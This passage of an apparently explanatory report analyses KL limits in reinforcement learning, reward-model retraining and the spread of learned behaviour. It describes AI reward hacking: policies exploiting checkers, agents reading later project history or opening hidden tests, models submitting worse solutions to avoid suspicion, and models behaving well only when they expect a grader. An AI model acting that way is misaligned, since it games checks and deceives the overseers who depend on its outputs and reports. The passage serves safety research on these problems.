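nats from its starting policy. The table gives this minimum for a final success rate of 90 percent.

| Starting success rate | Minimum KL from start (nats) |
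|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 |
| 10% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 3.8 |
| One in a million | 12.1 |
| One in a billion | 18.3 |

A model can become reliable at something it already does half the time by moving very little from its starting policy. Long tasks require more movement. An agent that has to get twenty steps right, and gets each right half the time, succeeds about once in a million tries, and a limit of 5 nats would let it succeed at most 41 percent of the time. A limit that keeps a model from reliably doing a new task can still let it cheat in a way it already knows. If the checker accepts an exploit that the starting policy uses once in a hundred tries, 5 nats is enough for the policy to use that exploit every time.

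How much developers lose by keeping a model near its starting policy depends on whether they need reinforcement learning to produce new abilities or only to make existing ones dependable. *What Outcome RL Buys* suggests that, in published recipes, it mostly makes existing abilities dependable. The paper separates the gains from reinforcement learning into finishing within a token budget, answering more reliably, and extending what the model can do, and concludes that training rarely does the last. If so, a moderate limit might give up little. But the models in the paper have at most 32 billion parameters, and the leading companies train much larger ones for longer.

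Sampling also limits what training can teach, with or without a penalty, because a success that is never sampled earns no reward. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) studies this with models of a game in which an agent can keep using a familiar key or switch to a hammer. When the switch occurred in 1 of 23 decisions in the training text, reinforcement learning with small groups of samples taught the model to switch in 9 of 10 runs and closed 83 percent of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was too rare, training strengthened the habit of using the key and left the model worse than before.

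Success on one task can still spread to others. In one run of the same experiment, the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules during training, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Developers can use such transfer to build abilities in stages, starting with tasks the model sometimes solves and moving to harder ones. The model can then end up far from its starting policy even if no single stage moves it far. An exploit learned on easy tasks could spread in the same way.

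### Can better feedback extend the safe distance?

The distance from the starting policy at which optimization begins to do harm can vary. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the decline, and their formula implied a further gain from retraining the reward model partway through. Ackermann and colleagues describe regular retraining on the current policy's responses as one of the established ways to keep a proxy accurate, and say KL penalties are used partly because retraining is expensive. If a developer retrains regularly, each proxy only has to stay accurate until the next one replaces it, so the original proxy doesn't need to be accurate far from the starting policy.

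Developers can improve programs that check answers in the same way. When they discover that agents read a project's later history, they can remove that history, and they can move the tests where agents can't open them. Such repairs let training go further before the proxy and the true objective diverge. They work less well against exploits that nobody notices, and a model that submits a worse solution to avoid suspicion makes its exploits harder to notice.

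Højmark and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty with the usual remedy for a faulty proxy, which is to add training examples on which the proxy and the true objective disagree. A reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the new grader will reward will pass those examples too. Training then improves its behaviour wherever it expects that grader, but may not change what it does when it expects no grader. They cite an earlier experiment in which training against misbehaviour carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders. Fresh feedback can correct mistakes that appear in the responses graders see, but developers also need tests, like the one with conflicting documents, that separate serving the grader from serving the user.
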